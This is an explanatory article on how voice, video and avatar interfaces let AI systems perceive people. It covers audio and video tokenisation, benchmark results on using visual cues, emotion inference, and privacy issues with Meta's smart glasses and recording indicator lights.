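# Voices, faces and cameras: how AI systems perceive people and present themselves

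## What a sensory interface to an AI system is

A sensory interface consists of the cameras, microphones, speakers, screens or robot bodies through which an AI system observes people's behaviour and responds to them. For decades, people normally used computers by typing, and the first popular AI chatbots worked the same way. Since 2023, the large AI companies have added speech, live video and animated faces, so people can now talk to an AI system, show it things, interrupt it and watch an on-screen character react.

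In one demonstration that Google released in September 2026, an insurance customer describes some damage and shows it to the camera while talking with an animated agent. Meanwhile, the claim form is filled in automatically, and other AI agents check the policy and prepare the papers for the claims adjuster, according to *Náklad 8 Kč za minutu?*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. Google staged the scene, so it doesn't show how often such calls go well, but it includes all the usual parts of a sensory interface.

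The camera and the microphone are the sensors. In Google's system, they send the model a stream of sound and one still picture per second, according to Google Cloud's developer documentation, the *Gemini Live API overview*. The model is the program that computes what to say and do. It plays a persona, here an obliging employee of the insurer, and speaks in a voice the insurer has picked. The avatar is the visible character, drawn or photorealistic, whose lips move with the speech. The customer doesn't see the background tools, which are the form, the policy records, and other models. The conversational model can hand jobs to these other models, which is called delegation. In the insurance scene, most of what decides whether the customer gets paid happens in this delegated work.

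### What the model computes

All current products of this kind have a language model at their centre. The model takes a sequence of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece, called a token. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word splits into several. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred runs. Engineers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, over enormous amounts of text, until its predictions improve. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

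The same machinery can process sound and pictures once software has converted them into tokens or something equivalent. Google even bills for its talking avatars by the token. SMARTmania reports that each second of speaking counts as 6,192 tokens and that a million tokens cost a dollar, so a minute of speaking costs about 37 cents. Sound is charged separately, and time in which the avatar only listens is free.

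Between the tokens that go in and the probabilities that come out, the model computes long lists of numbers, often several thousand at a time. Such a list is a hidden state. In the standard design, the last hidden state *h* yields the probabilities in two moves. The program multiplies *h* by a fixed table of numbers *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax rescales the scores so that they are all positive and add up to one:

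p(next token) = softmax(*W h*)

Much information is lost at this point, because the hidden state holds thousands of numbers and the listener gets one word. Two quite different hidden states can produce the same "yes". The numbers are called "hidden" only because they are not part of the output. Engineers who run the model can record them, but the customer on the call has only the voice and the face to go by.

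### Model, persona and avatar

In these systems the model, the persona and the avatar are separate, and a company can replace any of them without changing the others. People who hear a voice and see a face can easily take the two for one individual.

The persona is the character the model plays, including its name, manner and voice. A developer can create one with a paragraph of instructions. Google Cloud's *Práticas recomendadas com a API Live*, a page of advice for developers, recommends giving the model a clear role, such as a ship's captain who knows navigation and ship maintenance in the Age of Discovery. The same model can play that captain in one call while playing an insurance clerk in thousands of others.

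The avatar can come from a different company than the model. LiveAvatar, a service that supplies animated faces to developers (and is separate from Google's feature of nearly the same name), can connect to Google's Gemini, according to its documentation. The user's speech goes to Gemini, Gemini sends speech back, and LiveAvatar draws a face whose lips move to match it. The developer pays LiveAvatar one credit per minute for the video and pays Google separately for the model.

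Meta leaves much of the choice of interface for its personal agent, Muse, to the user. People can pick a name, create an avatar and set how the agent communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). India TV News' *Meta Muse Voice launched with real-time AI conversations and animated avatars* lists three ways to talk to it: a video call with the avatar, voice alone, or an ordinary chat window with the avatar beside it. The standard character is nicknamed Jolly. Perez's *Meta says US users can now video chat with their Muse AI* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, showed off a fluffy white dog instead.

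A developer can also replace the model behind the interface, where users can't see the change. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, the model that now speaks to users in ChatGPT, it had a second model, GPT-5.5, do the harder reasoning in the background. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep swapping newer models into that role. Users may hear no difference when it does. OpenAI also reworked its nine existing voices for GPT-Live, so familiar voices had a different model behind them.

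This makes ordinary sentences about such systems ambiguous. Suppose the insurance customer asks, "Have you checked my policy?" and the animated agent answers, "Yes, I have." Here "I" refers to the persona, but the conversational model produced the sentence, and a different agent did the checking, if any did. A complaint about that answer could concern the instructions that define the persona, the model that produced the answer, the agent that read the policy, or the connection between them, and the face would look the same in each case.

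### From ELIZA to speech-native models

People treated programs as someone to talk to well before programs had faces or voices. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described ELIZA, a program that replied in text to typed sentences. It looked for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a prepared reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it kept the word "hate" and returned "What makes you think I hate you?" Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could continue her conversation with it. The usual term for this is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human.

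Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, presented experimental evidence for the habit in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it higher than those who used a different one, much as people go easier on a colleague who is in the room. When asked later, participants denied that they would be polite to a computer. Text on a screen was enough to produce the effect, without a face or a voice.

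Faces came at the end of the 1990s with Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT. It had cameras and movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips, and its software distinguished praise from scolding by the melody of a person's voice. The software also continuously updated values for how aroused, how pleased and how open to contact the robot was meant to be, and used them to position the face. Anyone who knew the rule could therefore infer part of the program's state from the eyebrows. In the LiveAvatar arrangement, by contrast, the sound determines how the lips move.

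Justine Cassell, at the MIT Media Lab, studied how people use their bodies to manage a conversation. An "embodied conversational agent" is an on-screen character that uses gaze and gesture as well as speech to take turns, stress a point or show attention. The term is also the title of a book she co-edited in 2000. Her group's best-known example, Rea, was a life-sized estate agent on a projection screen. Cameras tracked the visitor's head and hands, and Rea stopped talking when the visitor began to speak or gesture.

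The voice assistants that became widely used, starting with Apple's Siri in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014, dropped nearly all of this. They had no face, and for years they mostly matched spoken requests to a fixed set of commands, such as setting a timer.

Language models brought back open-ended conversation. ChatGPT's first voice mode, in September 2023, was a cascaded system, in which one model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. *ChatGPT Is Killing Two Voice Modes. Why Is It Betting on Live?*, by Sunny K S, explains that the handoffs added delay and that the model writing the reply received the words without some of the cues in how the person had said them. In 2024 OpenAI replaced this system for Advanced Voice mode users with GPT-4o, a single speech-native model that took in and generated sound directly. It could respond to how fast somebody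 was talking, but it still waited for its turn. GPT-Live, from July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it takes in and produces speech at the same time.

Machines had faces and took turns in conversation decades ago, and people readily played along. But Kismet and Rea lacked a program that could converse on almost any subject and then act on what was said.

### What is on the market in late 2026

ChatGPT Voice has a voice and no face. In July, OpenAI said more than 150 million people a week used "features like Voice and Dictation"; dictation only turns speech into text, so fewer people than that hold spoken conversations. The company has since announced that voice usage nearly doubled after GPT-Live came out but, as Sunny K S points out, did not specify what it counts as usage. OpenAI will retire the two older voice modes on December 11, but live video and screen sharing will stay on the 2024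 system until GPT-Live can handle them, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*. Google has a consumer product, Gemini Live, and says 63% of Gemini users speak to Gemini aloud, according to Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*. Engadget's *Google adds creepy avatars to Gemini 3.8 live's agents* reports that the talking faces in the insurance demonstration belong to a separate feature, Live Avatar, which offers realistic or cartoon characters and is only for business customers. Meta launched Muse in September and opened video calls with its avatar to everyone in the United States in November. An on-screen face is a poor guide to what a system can see, since Muse receives the user's voice but no picture, as Perez notes, while ChatGPT's older voice mode has no face but can use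 the phone's camera.

### Three tasks of oversight

Oversight means people's ability to observe what an AI system does, understand why, and correct or stop it. These people may be the customer on the call, the insurer that deployed the agent, or the company that trained the model, and they have very different means of doing so. The central question about sensory interfaces is how they affect each of these tasks, because the same face or voice may make one easier and another harder.

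A voice interface can leave a record of a conversation and keep the user informed while work goes on elsewhere. Google Cloud documents that Google's system can supply written transcripts of both sides of a spoken conversation. Google DeepMind's product page *Live dialogue* describes a model that "narrates its progress in real time". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that in October ChatGPT's voice gained a wider range of short phrases for telling users that it is searching. These updates are useful, but they are still the conversational model's account of the work, and a customer who is busy talking to a pleasant face may never look at the form the system is filling in.

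It is harder to judge whether a system understands the user. GPT-Live says "mhmm" or "got it" while the user speaks, which OpenAI says is "so you know it's following along". Such a signal is fair evidence of attention when it comes from a human listener, but for a model it is another output, and researchers would have to test whether it corresponds to anything in the hidden state. Kismet's eyebrows moved according to a known rule, but users have no such rule for interpreting an "mhmm". They may still treat it as evidence of attention, out of the habit that Reeves and Nass described.

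Users can easily interrupt a voice interface by talking over it, but stopping its speech may not stop a task it has started. Since September 23, 2026, ChatGPT users whose plan includes OpenAI's Work feature have been able to ask by voice for documents, spreadsheets, and tasks in connected apps or a web browser. OpenAI notes that if the user ends the call before such a task is finished, the task can continue in text. This is convenient for someone who only wanted to put the phone down, but someone who hung up because the task was going wrong still has to find out whether it is running and where to stop it.

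## How a model hears and sees a person

A customer who wants the animated insurance agent to stop can say "wait", sigh, or hold up a hand. The agent can respond only if that signal reaches the model. Software converts the sound and picture into lists of numbers, and each step of the conversion discards some information.

### From the microphone to the model

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, and the list of measurements is called the waveform. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of conversational models, streamed sound at 16,000 to 24,000 measurements a second, depending on the model. The lower rate can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz (half the measurement rate), which is enough for clear speech. At that rate, a two-second sentence is 32,000 numbers, none of which means much by itself.

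Most speech software next computes a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. The software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. A Fourier transform splits each window into its component frequencies, and the software adds up the energy in about 80 bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, because people distinguish low pitches more finely. A common formula for this "mel" scale, with *f* in hertz, is

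m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The step from 200 to 300 hertz covers about 119 units on this scale, compared with only 24 for the step from 4,000 to 4,100. With 100 windows a second and 80 bands, the two-second sentence becomes 16,000 numbers. A pause, a sigh or a slammed door each leaves a recognisable pattern in them.

Some models use audio tokens instead. A compression network replaces each short stretch of sound with entries from a catalogue that it learned in training. Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, processes 12.5 steps a second with eight tokens per step, or 100 tokens a second. A transcript of the same speech would need about four text tokens a second.

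The last step produces an embedding, a list of numbers in the format the language model uses. The program looks up the embedding for a text token in a table, but computes the one for a slice of a spectrogram using numbers learned in training.

### What a transcript leaves out

In a cascaded system, the language model receives only the transcript. Suppose the insurance agent proposes a payment and the customer replies, "Okay, that's fine." One customer says it at once in a level voice. Another waits two seconds, sighs and says it slowly, while somebody in the room mutters that it isn't enough. A program that transcribes only the main speaker's words produces the same three words for both. If the customer spoke over the agent's next sentence, the transcript wouldn't show which part of the offer the reply was meant for.

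Developers can restore some of what a transcript loses. Timestamps on each word preserve pauses and overlaps, and a second model can describe the tone. Mazumdar and colleagues had to do both for their test, because speech recognition routinely removed laughter. In one clip, the transcript of a listener reads "Okay. Oh, sure," and a separate description of the sound adds a long, breathy giggle and a gasp.

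A system that transcribes speech first also has to settle on the words without using the video. ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026), which announces a model that processes sound and video together, gives the example of words that sound alike, where the scene in front of the camera may show which one the user meant. The scene may also show what "this" refers to when a user asks, "How do I do this?" A model that receives only the transcript can't take a sigh or a pointing finger into account, though a model that does receive them may still misinterpret them.

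### From the camera to the model

A webcam commonly takes 30 pictures a second. The software passes on a small share of them, one per second in Google's system, and cuts each into square patches. *Interaction Models*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a model that uses patches of 40 by 40 pixels. This divides a picture of 1280 by 720 pixels into 32 × 18 = 576 patches. Each patch holds 4,800 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel.

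A network converts each patch into an embedding, and the model then relates the patches to one another and to the sound. Small cues occupy very little of this input. A face is about five eyes wide, so if the customer's face is 200 pixels wide, each eye is about 40, the width of a single patch. The customer's gaze therefore affects only two or three of the 576 patches.

The number of embeddings is also part of the reason companies send the model so few video frames. In this example, sending one frame per second adds 576 embeddings a second, and sending all 30 would add 17,280. Developers can shrink the picture or merge patches to save computation, but this loses detail.

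Many models use separate encoders, networks already trained on sound or pictures, to convert their input into numbers they can process. The speech recogniser Whisper, for instance, contains an encoder trained to transcribe speech. Reusing such an encoder saves training, but it may not preserve sounds that transcripts usually leave out, such as sighs.

Thinking Machines Lab's model processes sound and images without large encoders. It takes in sound as dMel, a format that rounds the energy in each spectrogram band to one of a few levels, and a small layer turns these levels into embeddings. A small network turns image patches into embeddings. The company trains these parts from scratch together with the main model, so the whole system can learn which details matter.

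The company's results are mixed. On a test of how models cope with interruptions and background speech, its model scored 77.8, and the best competitor scored 54.3. But on questions about an action someone performs on camera, it got 54.0% right, behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Omni at 59.0% and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 (on its minimal reasoning setting) at 57.5%. The models differ in much more than their input stages, so these scores can't show how much the light preprocessing helped or hurt.

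### What one picture per second can catch

Suppose a system takes *r* pictures a second and a gesture lasts *d* seconds. If the gesture is equally likely to begin at any moment between two pictures, an average of *r* × *d* pictures will show it. The probability that at least one does is also *r* × *d*, up to a maximum of 1.

At one picture per second, a one-second gesture appears in only one picture, and a half-second nod has a 50% chance of being missed entirely. If the customer takes 0.3 seconds to raise a hand, holds it up for 0.4 seconds and lowers it in 0.3, the picture has a 40% chance of showing the hand fully raised. Otherwise it shows the hand partway, and the model can't tell from it whether the hand was going up or down. The picture is taken half a second after the movement begins, on average, and up to a full second after.

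A single picture also can't show how long a glance lasted. If the customer looks away for a second, the picture may show it, but a glance of a fifth of a second could have produced the same picture. People often look away while they think, so the length of a glance helps show whether they have finished speaking. Detecting any movement requires at least two views, which two pictures a second would guarantee for a one-second gesture. The microphone supplies at least 16,000 measurements each second.

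### How VideoFDB tests the use of video

Mazumdar and colleagues, from the chip company NVIDIA and the data company David AI, tested whether models make use of such cues. They cut 237 clips from real two-person video calls among English speakers in the United States and Canada. Annotators marked one event in each clip, from a list of eleven types:

- looking away during a pause
- pausing in mid-sentence
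- coughing, scratching or adjusting one's hair
- interrupting with a gesture or expression
- showing an emotion in the face
- giving feedback with the face, such as a smile
- laughing
- interrupting in words
- giving brief spoken feedback, such as "mhmm"
- handing over the turn
- mirroring the other person's emotion

The researchers streamed one person's side of the call to a model in real time, with the model taking the other person's place. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the reply from 0 to 5. The perception scores covered whether the conversation ran smoothly (fluency), whether the model timed its speech sensibly around the event (flow), and whether what it said fitted the event (visual grounding).

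GPT-4o graded each clip from transcripts, timings and another model's description of the user's video. It didn't watch the video itself, so a mistake in the description could distort the grade. Mazumdar and colleagues compared its grades with those of two other models, and between 77% and 89% of paired grades were within one point. Agreement was weakest on visual grounding, so the averages are more reliable than the grade for any single clip. People might also grade differently from all three models.

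The same judge gave the people who took part in the calls an average grade of 4.20. The researchers ran each model twice on the same clips, once with sound and video and once with sound alone.

| | Overall, with video | Overall, sound only | Visual grounding, with video | Visual grounding, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original calls | 4.20 | – | 4.24 | – |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.63 | 3.10 |
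| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.37 | 3.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 2.84 | 3.03 | 3.16 | 3.03 |
| gpt-realtime | 2.75 | 2.97 | 3.02 | 3.59 |
| gpt-realtime-mini | 2.73 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| VITA-1.5 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 3.02 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 1.19 | 1.72 | 1.54 | 2.15 |

The two Gemini models are Google's and the two gpt-realtime models are OpenAI's. Anyone can download the other three.

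In Mazumdar and colleagues' table, the overall score fell for six models when video was added and stayed level for Gemini 2.5, although they conclude that video lowered perception scores in every model family. Visual grounding improved for three models. MiniCPM-o improved most on facial expressions, where its score rose from 1.67 to 3.00.

Fluency is the clearest case, because all seven models scored lower on it with video. If video had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would fall about once in 128 tries. That somewhat overstates the evidence, since the models were tested on the same clips and some share a developer. Several of the drops are also small. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.15 with video and 3.40 without, each with a margin of about 0.4 either way.

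A model can score high on an event without noticing it. When a user scratches or adjusts their hair, the right response is usually to carry on. Most of the models scored a perfect 5.00 on this event with the video switched off.

More pictures per second didn't solve the problem either. MiniCPM-o was the only model that let the researchers choose the rate, and they tried between one and ten pictures a second. It did best at two. By ten, its overall score had fallen to 2.81 and its speech had become increasingly incoherent. Mazumdar and colleagues suggest that the extra pictures overload the part of the model that combines sight and speech. The highest rates may also have been unfamiliar to the model, since its developers describe training it on one to five pictures a second, but that wouldn't explain why its performance was already declining above two.

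### Describing the user and ignoring the video

The researchers found two main ways video went wrong. In one, which they call "captioning collapse", the model describes the user instead of talking with them. If somebody pauses to think and looks at the ceiling, the model might remark that they are wearing headphones and looking up. Mini-Omni2 did this in about nine clips out of ten, but conversed normally when it received only sound. The full gpt-realtime model did it more mildly, sometimes opening with phrases like "I can see you're". VITA-1.5 described the user in about one clip in six and often claimed that it could neither see nor hear.

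One plausible cause is training. Developers often teach models about images using captions and questions about what a picture contains, and neither gives a model practice in noticing a look and waiting silently. Mazumdar and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they find that current models use video mainly to answer explicit questions about it.

The other failure, "visual-stream ignorance", is harder for a user to notice. With gpt-realtime-mini, the replies with and without video were paraphrases of each other, and the video rarely changed their timing. The user's camera would still be on, and somebody who has just shown the system a document and received a sensible answer may reasonably expect it to react to a frown too.

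Interruptions by gesture or expression are the events most relevant to stopping a system. The test requires the model to stop talking within 1.5 seconds, but at one picture per second, the first picture of the gesture can arrive up to a second late. Gemini 3.1 yielded correctly 40% of the time with video and 60% without, while Gemini 2.5 did so 20% of the time either way. MiniCPM-o scored 4.06 on these clips, close to the human score of 4.12. The figures are rough because there are only eight clips, but they are a reason to say "stop" aloud rather than rely on a gesture.

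### Avatars that cannot react while the user speaks

VideoFDB also covers faces. It connects Gemini 2.5 to two services, Anam and Keyframe, that animate a face from the model's speech, as LiveAvatar does, so nothing prompts the face to nod or look sympathetic while the user is talking and the model is silent.

The combined systems kept a conversation going fairly well, scoring 3.48 and 3.43 for fluency against 4.42 for people. They did much worse at matching their nonverbal signals to the moment, where Anam scored 1.71 and Keyframe 1.13 against 3.18 for people. When the user laughed, Anam scored 0.14 and Keyframe zero. Both scored zero for silent feedback such as a smile, but the people in the original calls averaged only 1.75, so the judge may be missing subtle expressions.

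The avatars were also slow, so a remark that called for a smile may be over before they respond. Mazumdar and colleagues describe them as 2.8 to 3.5 seconds behind people, but in their table those figures are the avatars' total response times. People took 0.9 seconds, so the lag is closer to 1.9 to 2.6 seconds.

These limits arise because speech alone drives the face. The researchers propose faces that can move independently of speech, or a single model that produces both speech and facial movement. Until then, a blank face during the user's turn is poor evidence that the system has missed something.

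### Newer models

The VideoFDB scores date from May 2026, before GPT-Live, Gemini 3.8 Live and SeedRealtime launched. GPT-Live can't yet handle live video, so it couldn't be tested on the video half.

SeedRealtime, which ByteDance launched in August, is a more direct attempt at what VideoFDB measures. In the company's demonstrations, it points out that a user is pouring whole coffee beans into an espresso machine's filter holder, and announces a museum piece when the camera passes it. ByteDance Seed reports that, in its own evaluation with human judges, SeedRealtime had half as many problems with conversational pacing as cascaded systems. The result is encouraging, but cascaded systems are easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of video from that of continuous listening.

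*DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026), a more recent independent test published in October, has 525 samples and six tasks, such as warning a user about a mistake, counting repeated movements, and telling from gaze and context whether a remark is meant for the model. A response counts as on time if it begins after the necessary evidence has appeared and before the moment has passed. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the highest average, with 53.77% on time, followed by Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime with 41.43% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with 40.58%.

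All three took less than a second to respond on average, so speed wasn't the main problem. Results varied widely by task. When a user made a visible mistake in a practical job, GPT-Realtime-2.1 always spoke up in time, and about 65% of its responses were correct and useful. When a danger emerged gradually from what someone was saying, it spoke up in time in only 20% of cases.

MiniCPM-o, the best model on VideoFDB, averaged just 15% on time in DIVE. A model that waits well through somebody's pause can evidently still be bad at speaking up about what it sees. Chen and colleagues leave testing the models with the video switched off to future work, so DIVE can't show whether newer models still converse more smoothly without a picture.

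## What cameras and microphones record and infer about people

If the model overlooks a frown during a video call and the company keeps the video, another program or a human reviewer can find the frown later. A system can therefore collect a great deal about people even if it responds poorly to them.

### Capture, inference and storage

When the insurance customer shows damage on a video call, the camera also captures the room behind it, and the microphone picks up anyone talking nearby. Software may then infer things the customer never offered. It can use a face or voice to identify the customer or estimate their age, and it may treat a hoarse voice as a sign of a cold or a raised voice as a sign of annoyance. The insurer then decides what to keep, such as the whole video, a transcript, or a one-line note saying "customer agitated".

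Information inferred from a video can remain after the video is deleted. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, describes Meta's plan for glasses that sense their surroundings continuously. Meta would discard the footage but keep data extracted from it, which AI models could then search. Although this is meant to intrude less on privacy, a searchable note that a passerby entered a clinic on Tuesday could matter more to that person than a blurry video of it.

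A device can also make inferences first and use them to select what it stores. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* describes a feature in which the glasses continuously take low-resolution pictures and record a video clip when the AI recognises something worth keeping, such as a birthday cake or a soccer goal.

Even data without a face or a name can identify people. Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026), in *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, cite research that used 100 seconds of motion data from virtual-reality headsets to pick one person out of 55,541 with 94.33% accuracy. They add that other researchers dispute how well such results carry over between applications.

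### One question to Meta's glasses

Meta's smart glasses look much like ordinary glasses but have a camera, microphones and small speakers. Suppose a tourist wearing a recent pair in a café says, "Hey Meta, translate this menu." A friend is talking across the table, and a stranger sits in view behind the menu.

The wake word, "Hey Meta", activates the assistant. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company processes a recording of the request to make a transcript, and also collects details such as the audio's length. The recording includes background sound, so the friend may be on it too. By default, Meta keeps the recording and transcript for up to a year to improve its products. It deletes recordings of accidental activations within 90 days of detecting them.

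Trained reviewers listen to some of the recordings at an altered pitch, which disguises the voice but leaves the words intelligible, including any name or address mentioned. The tourist can delete the recording in the app. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports that wearers in the European Union can opt out of having recordings stored, but those in the United States no longer can. The friend doesn't have the tourist's app and may not know the recording exists.

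The picture of the menu follows different rules. Meta (2026) says that "You, and only you" can see your photos and videos unless you share them, but this applies to pictures taken for the wearer's own gallery. The menu picture never appears there. Engadget's *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* explains that Meta has been storing such images, using them for training and sometimes sending them to contractors abroad. Since September 2026 wearers have been able to opt out, though the opt-out doesn't cover sound. If a wearer opts out, Meta promises not to keep the picture after answering the question.

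People who review footage from Meta's AI glasses may see private material. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* summarises an investigation by the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten. Workers at a contractor in Nairobi told the reporters they had seen people undressing or having sex, and bank cards that wearers had filmed by accident. Software is supposed to blur faces, but the workers said it sometimes failed, and a former Meta employee confirmed this.

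Storing a voice recording for a year isn't technically necessary. According to Meta's *Voice Dictation Privacy Notice* (2026), the company deletes both the recording and the transcript of dictation on its Quest headsets once it has turned the speech into text, and it offers a version that runs entirely on the device. Translating a menu is harder than dictation, but the tourist would get the same translation without the year of storage, which is for improving later products.

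### Inferring emotion from faces and voices

Companies advertise that their systems can detect emotion. *Gemini Live API Now GA on Vertex AI* (Blanc-paques, 2025), which announces the general release of Google's Gemini Live API to business customers, describes an agent that "captures the emotion in their voice" and a model that uses pitch and pace to work out intent and tone. The announcement gives no accuracy figures. Software can measure pitch directly from the waveform, but it has to infer emotion, and a fast, high voice may come from anger, excitement or hurry.

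Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than a thousand papers in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) to examine whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, whether they make that face only when they feel that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. Barrett and her colleagues point out that many older studies found strong agreement about which emotion a face showed because they used posed faces and had participants choose from a short list of emotion words.

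A calculation shows why this is a problem for an automatic system. Suppose 10% of callers are angry, angry callers scowl 30% of the time, and everyone else scowls 10% of the time (the two 10% figures are invented). Then

P(angry | scowl) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 25%

The scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 25%. That is useful to somebody who can ask what's wrong, but a system that records "angry" every time it detects a scowl will be wrong three times out of four. It will also miss 70% of the angry callers.

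Other researchers think faces are more informative than this. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that similar expressions tend to appear in similar situations. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but a pattern across millions of videos can still be a weak guide to what one caller feels.

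A multimodal model can use a person's words, voice and surroundings as well as their face. Recent tests suggest that this helps, but not enough. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) covers both the emotions that people in a video express and those that the video evokes in viewers. The best model on evoked emotion was Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, which uses sound and video together and scored 60.09%. Models did slightly better on expressed emotion. Models that received only sound did worse than the others, so reading emotions over the phone may be less reliable.

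Average scores can also hide large differences between emotions. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports tests of Emotion-LLaMA, an emotion-recognition model, on a collection of film clips labelled with seven emotions. After training on the collection, the model classified 77.06% of the clips correctly, but the rate was 93.05% for happy clips, 44.20% for fearful ones and 3.45% for those showing disgust. Without that training, it recognised 3.31% of the fearful clips. Newer models may do better than Emotion-LLaMA, which dates from 2024, but the survey also finds that general-purpose models without further training do worse than specialised ones.

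The correct answer for each film clip is the emotion human viewers thought the character was showing, which the actor may not have felt. So a model with a perfect score would judge faces as those viewers do, and Barrett and colleagues' doubts would apply to it as they do to people.

### Why people misjudge what a system senses

Meta's Muse avatar receives only sound, so its drawn eyes, unlike a person's or an animal's, are no guide to what it can see. According to Perez, it uses "subtle expressions and gestures" to match the tone of the conversation, so a user who speaks warmly may get a friendly look back and conclude that the avatar noticed their smile. They may also expect it to notice that they look ill. Meta plans to bring these conversations to its glasses, which do have cameras, and the avatar's drawn eyes would not show whether the camera was in use.

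People can also wrongly assume that a device without a face isn't recording them. Consumer Reports found that the status light on many webcams comes on for the camera but not when only the microphone is active, so somebody could be listening while the light is off.

Familiarity with ordinary cameras also misleads people about when they are being recorded. Someone taking a picture with a phone normally has to raise it and point it, which gives others a chance to object or step aside. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that people wearing camera glasses can record with a voice command or a light touch.

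Inference is even harder to notice because it happens in software, often on a distant server. Freiberger and colleagues cite research showing that headset users often assume the device tracks only their physical movements, and overlook what a company could infer from those movements about their emotions or mental effort.

### Whether people notice recording lights

Manufacturers' usual remedy is a small light. *Somebody's Watching Me?*, a 2015 study by Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, tested how well one works on a laptop. The researchers told 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. While the participants read, wrote, played a game or watched a video, the webcam and a blue light beside its lens came on for ten seconds. Both came on again while the participants filled in a paper test in front of the laptop. The researchers checked in three ways whether people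 had noticed.

| | During the computer task | During the paper test |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or camera unprompted | 27.6% | 0% |
| Picked the light from a list of possible events | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Looked into the camera, according to the recording | 48.9% | 4.3% |

Of the 44 people who picked the light from the list after the computer task, 20 didn't also pick "the webcam began recording", so they may not have understood what the light meant. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added large symbols on the screen, and 93% of participants noticed during computer tasks and 59% during other tasks. These participants were sitting right in front of the light, so they could see it more easily than a stranger across a street could.

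Most of the evidence on camera glasses is opinions and reports. For *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues had 15 people keep diaries about wearing the glasses and then interviewed them. According to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, the wearers reported that glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity could keep others from noticing or understanding the glasses' indicator light. The study didn't measure how many bystanders saw the light.

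Wang and colleagues surveyed 525 people in China, 293 as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered the lights sufficient. Common complaints were that the lights are too small, are hard to see in bright surroundings and aren't understood by people unfamiliar with them. The two groups disagreed more about recording itself. Wearers rated filming a workout among strangers in a gym 4.17 out of 7 for reasonableness, slightly above the midpoint, while bystanders rated their privacy concern about it 5.46. Most respondents had university degrees, and their answers may not match how they would act in practice.

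The light wouldn't alert the stranger behind the menu in the café, even if they were watching for it. Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* reports that on newer models the light blinks when the wearer takes photos or videos for the gallery but stays dark when an AI feature uses the camera. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) defends this by saying that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI interaction, and adds that Meta removes key identifying information from these images.

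People do get used to signals, so the worry is reasonable. But the policy assumes that bystanders care mainly about whether the wearer saves a picture, when some may care just as much about whether Meta does. (On the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, the light comes on for every use of the camera.)

Meta has worked hard to make the light reliable for the recordings that trigger it. The company has disabled the cameras on thousands of glasses whose owners had blocked or damaged the light. In August 2026 it also began closing a loophole that let people start a recording and then cover the light, according to Engadget's *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*. These changes make secret filming harder, but they don't make AI use more visible.

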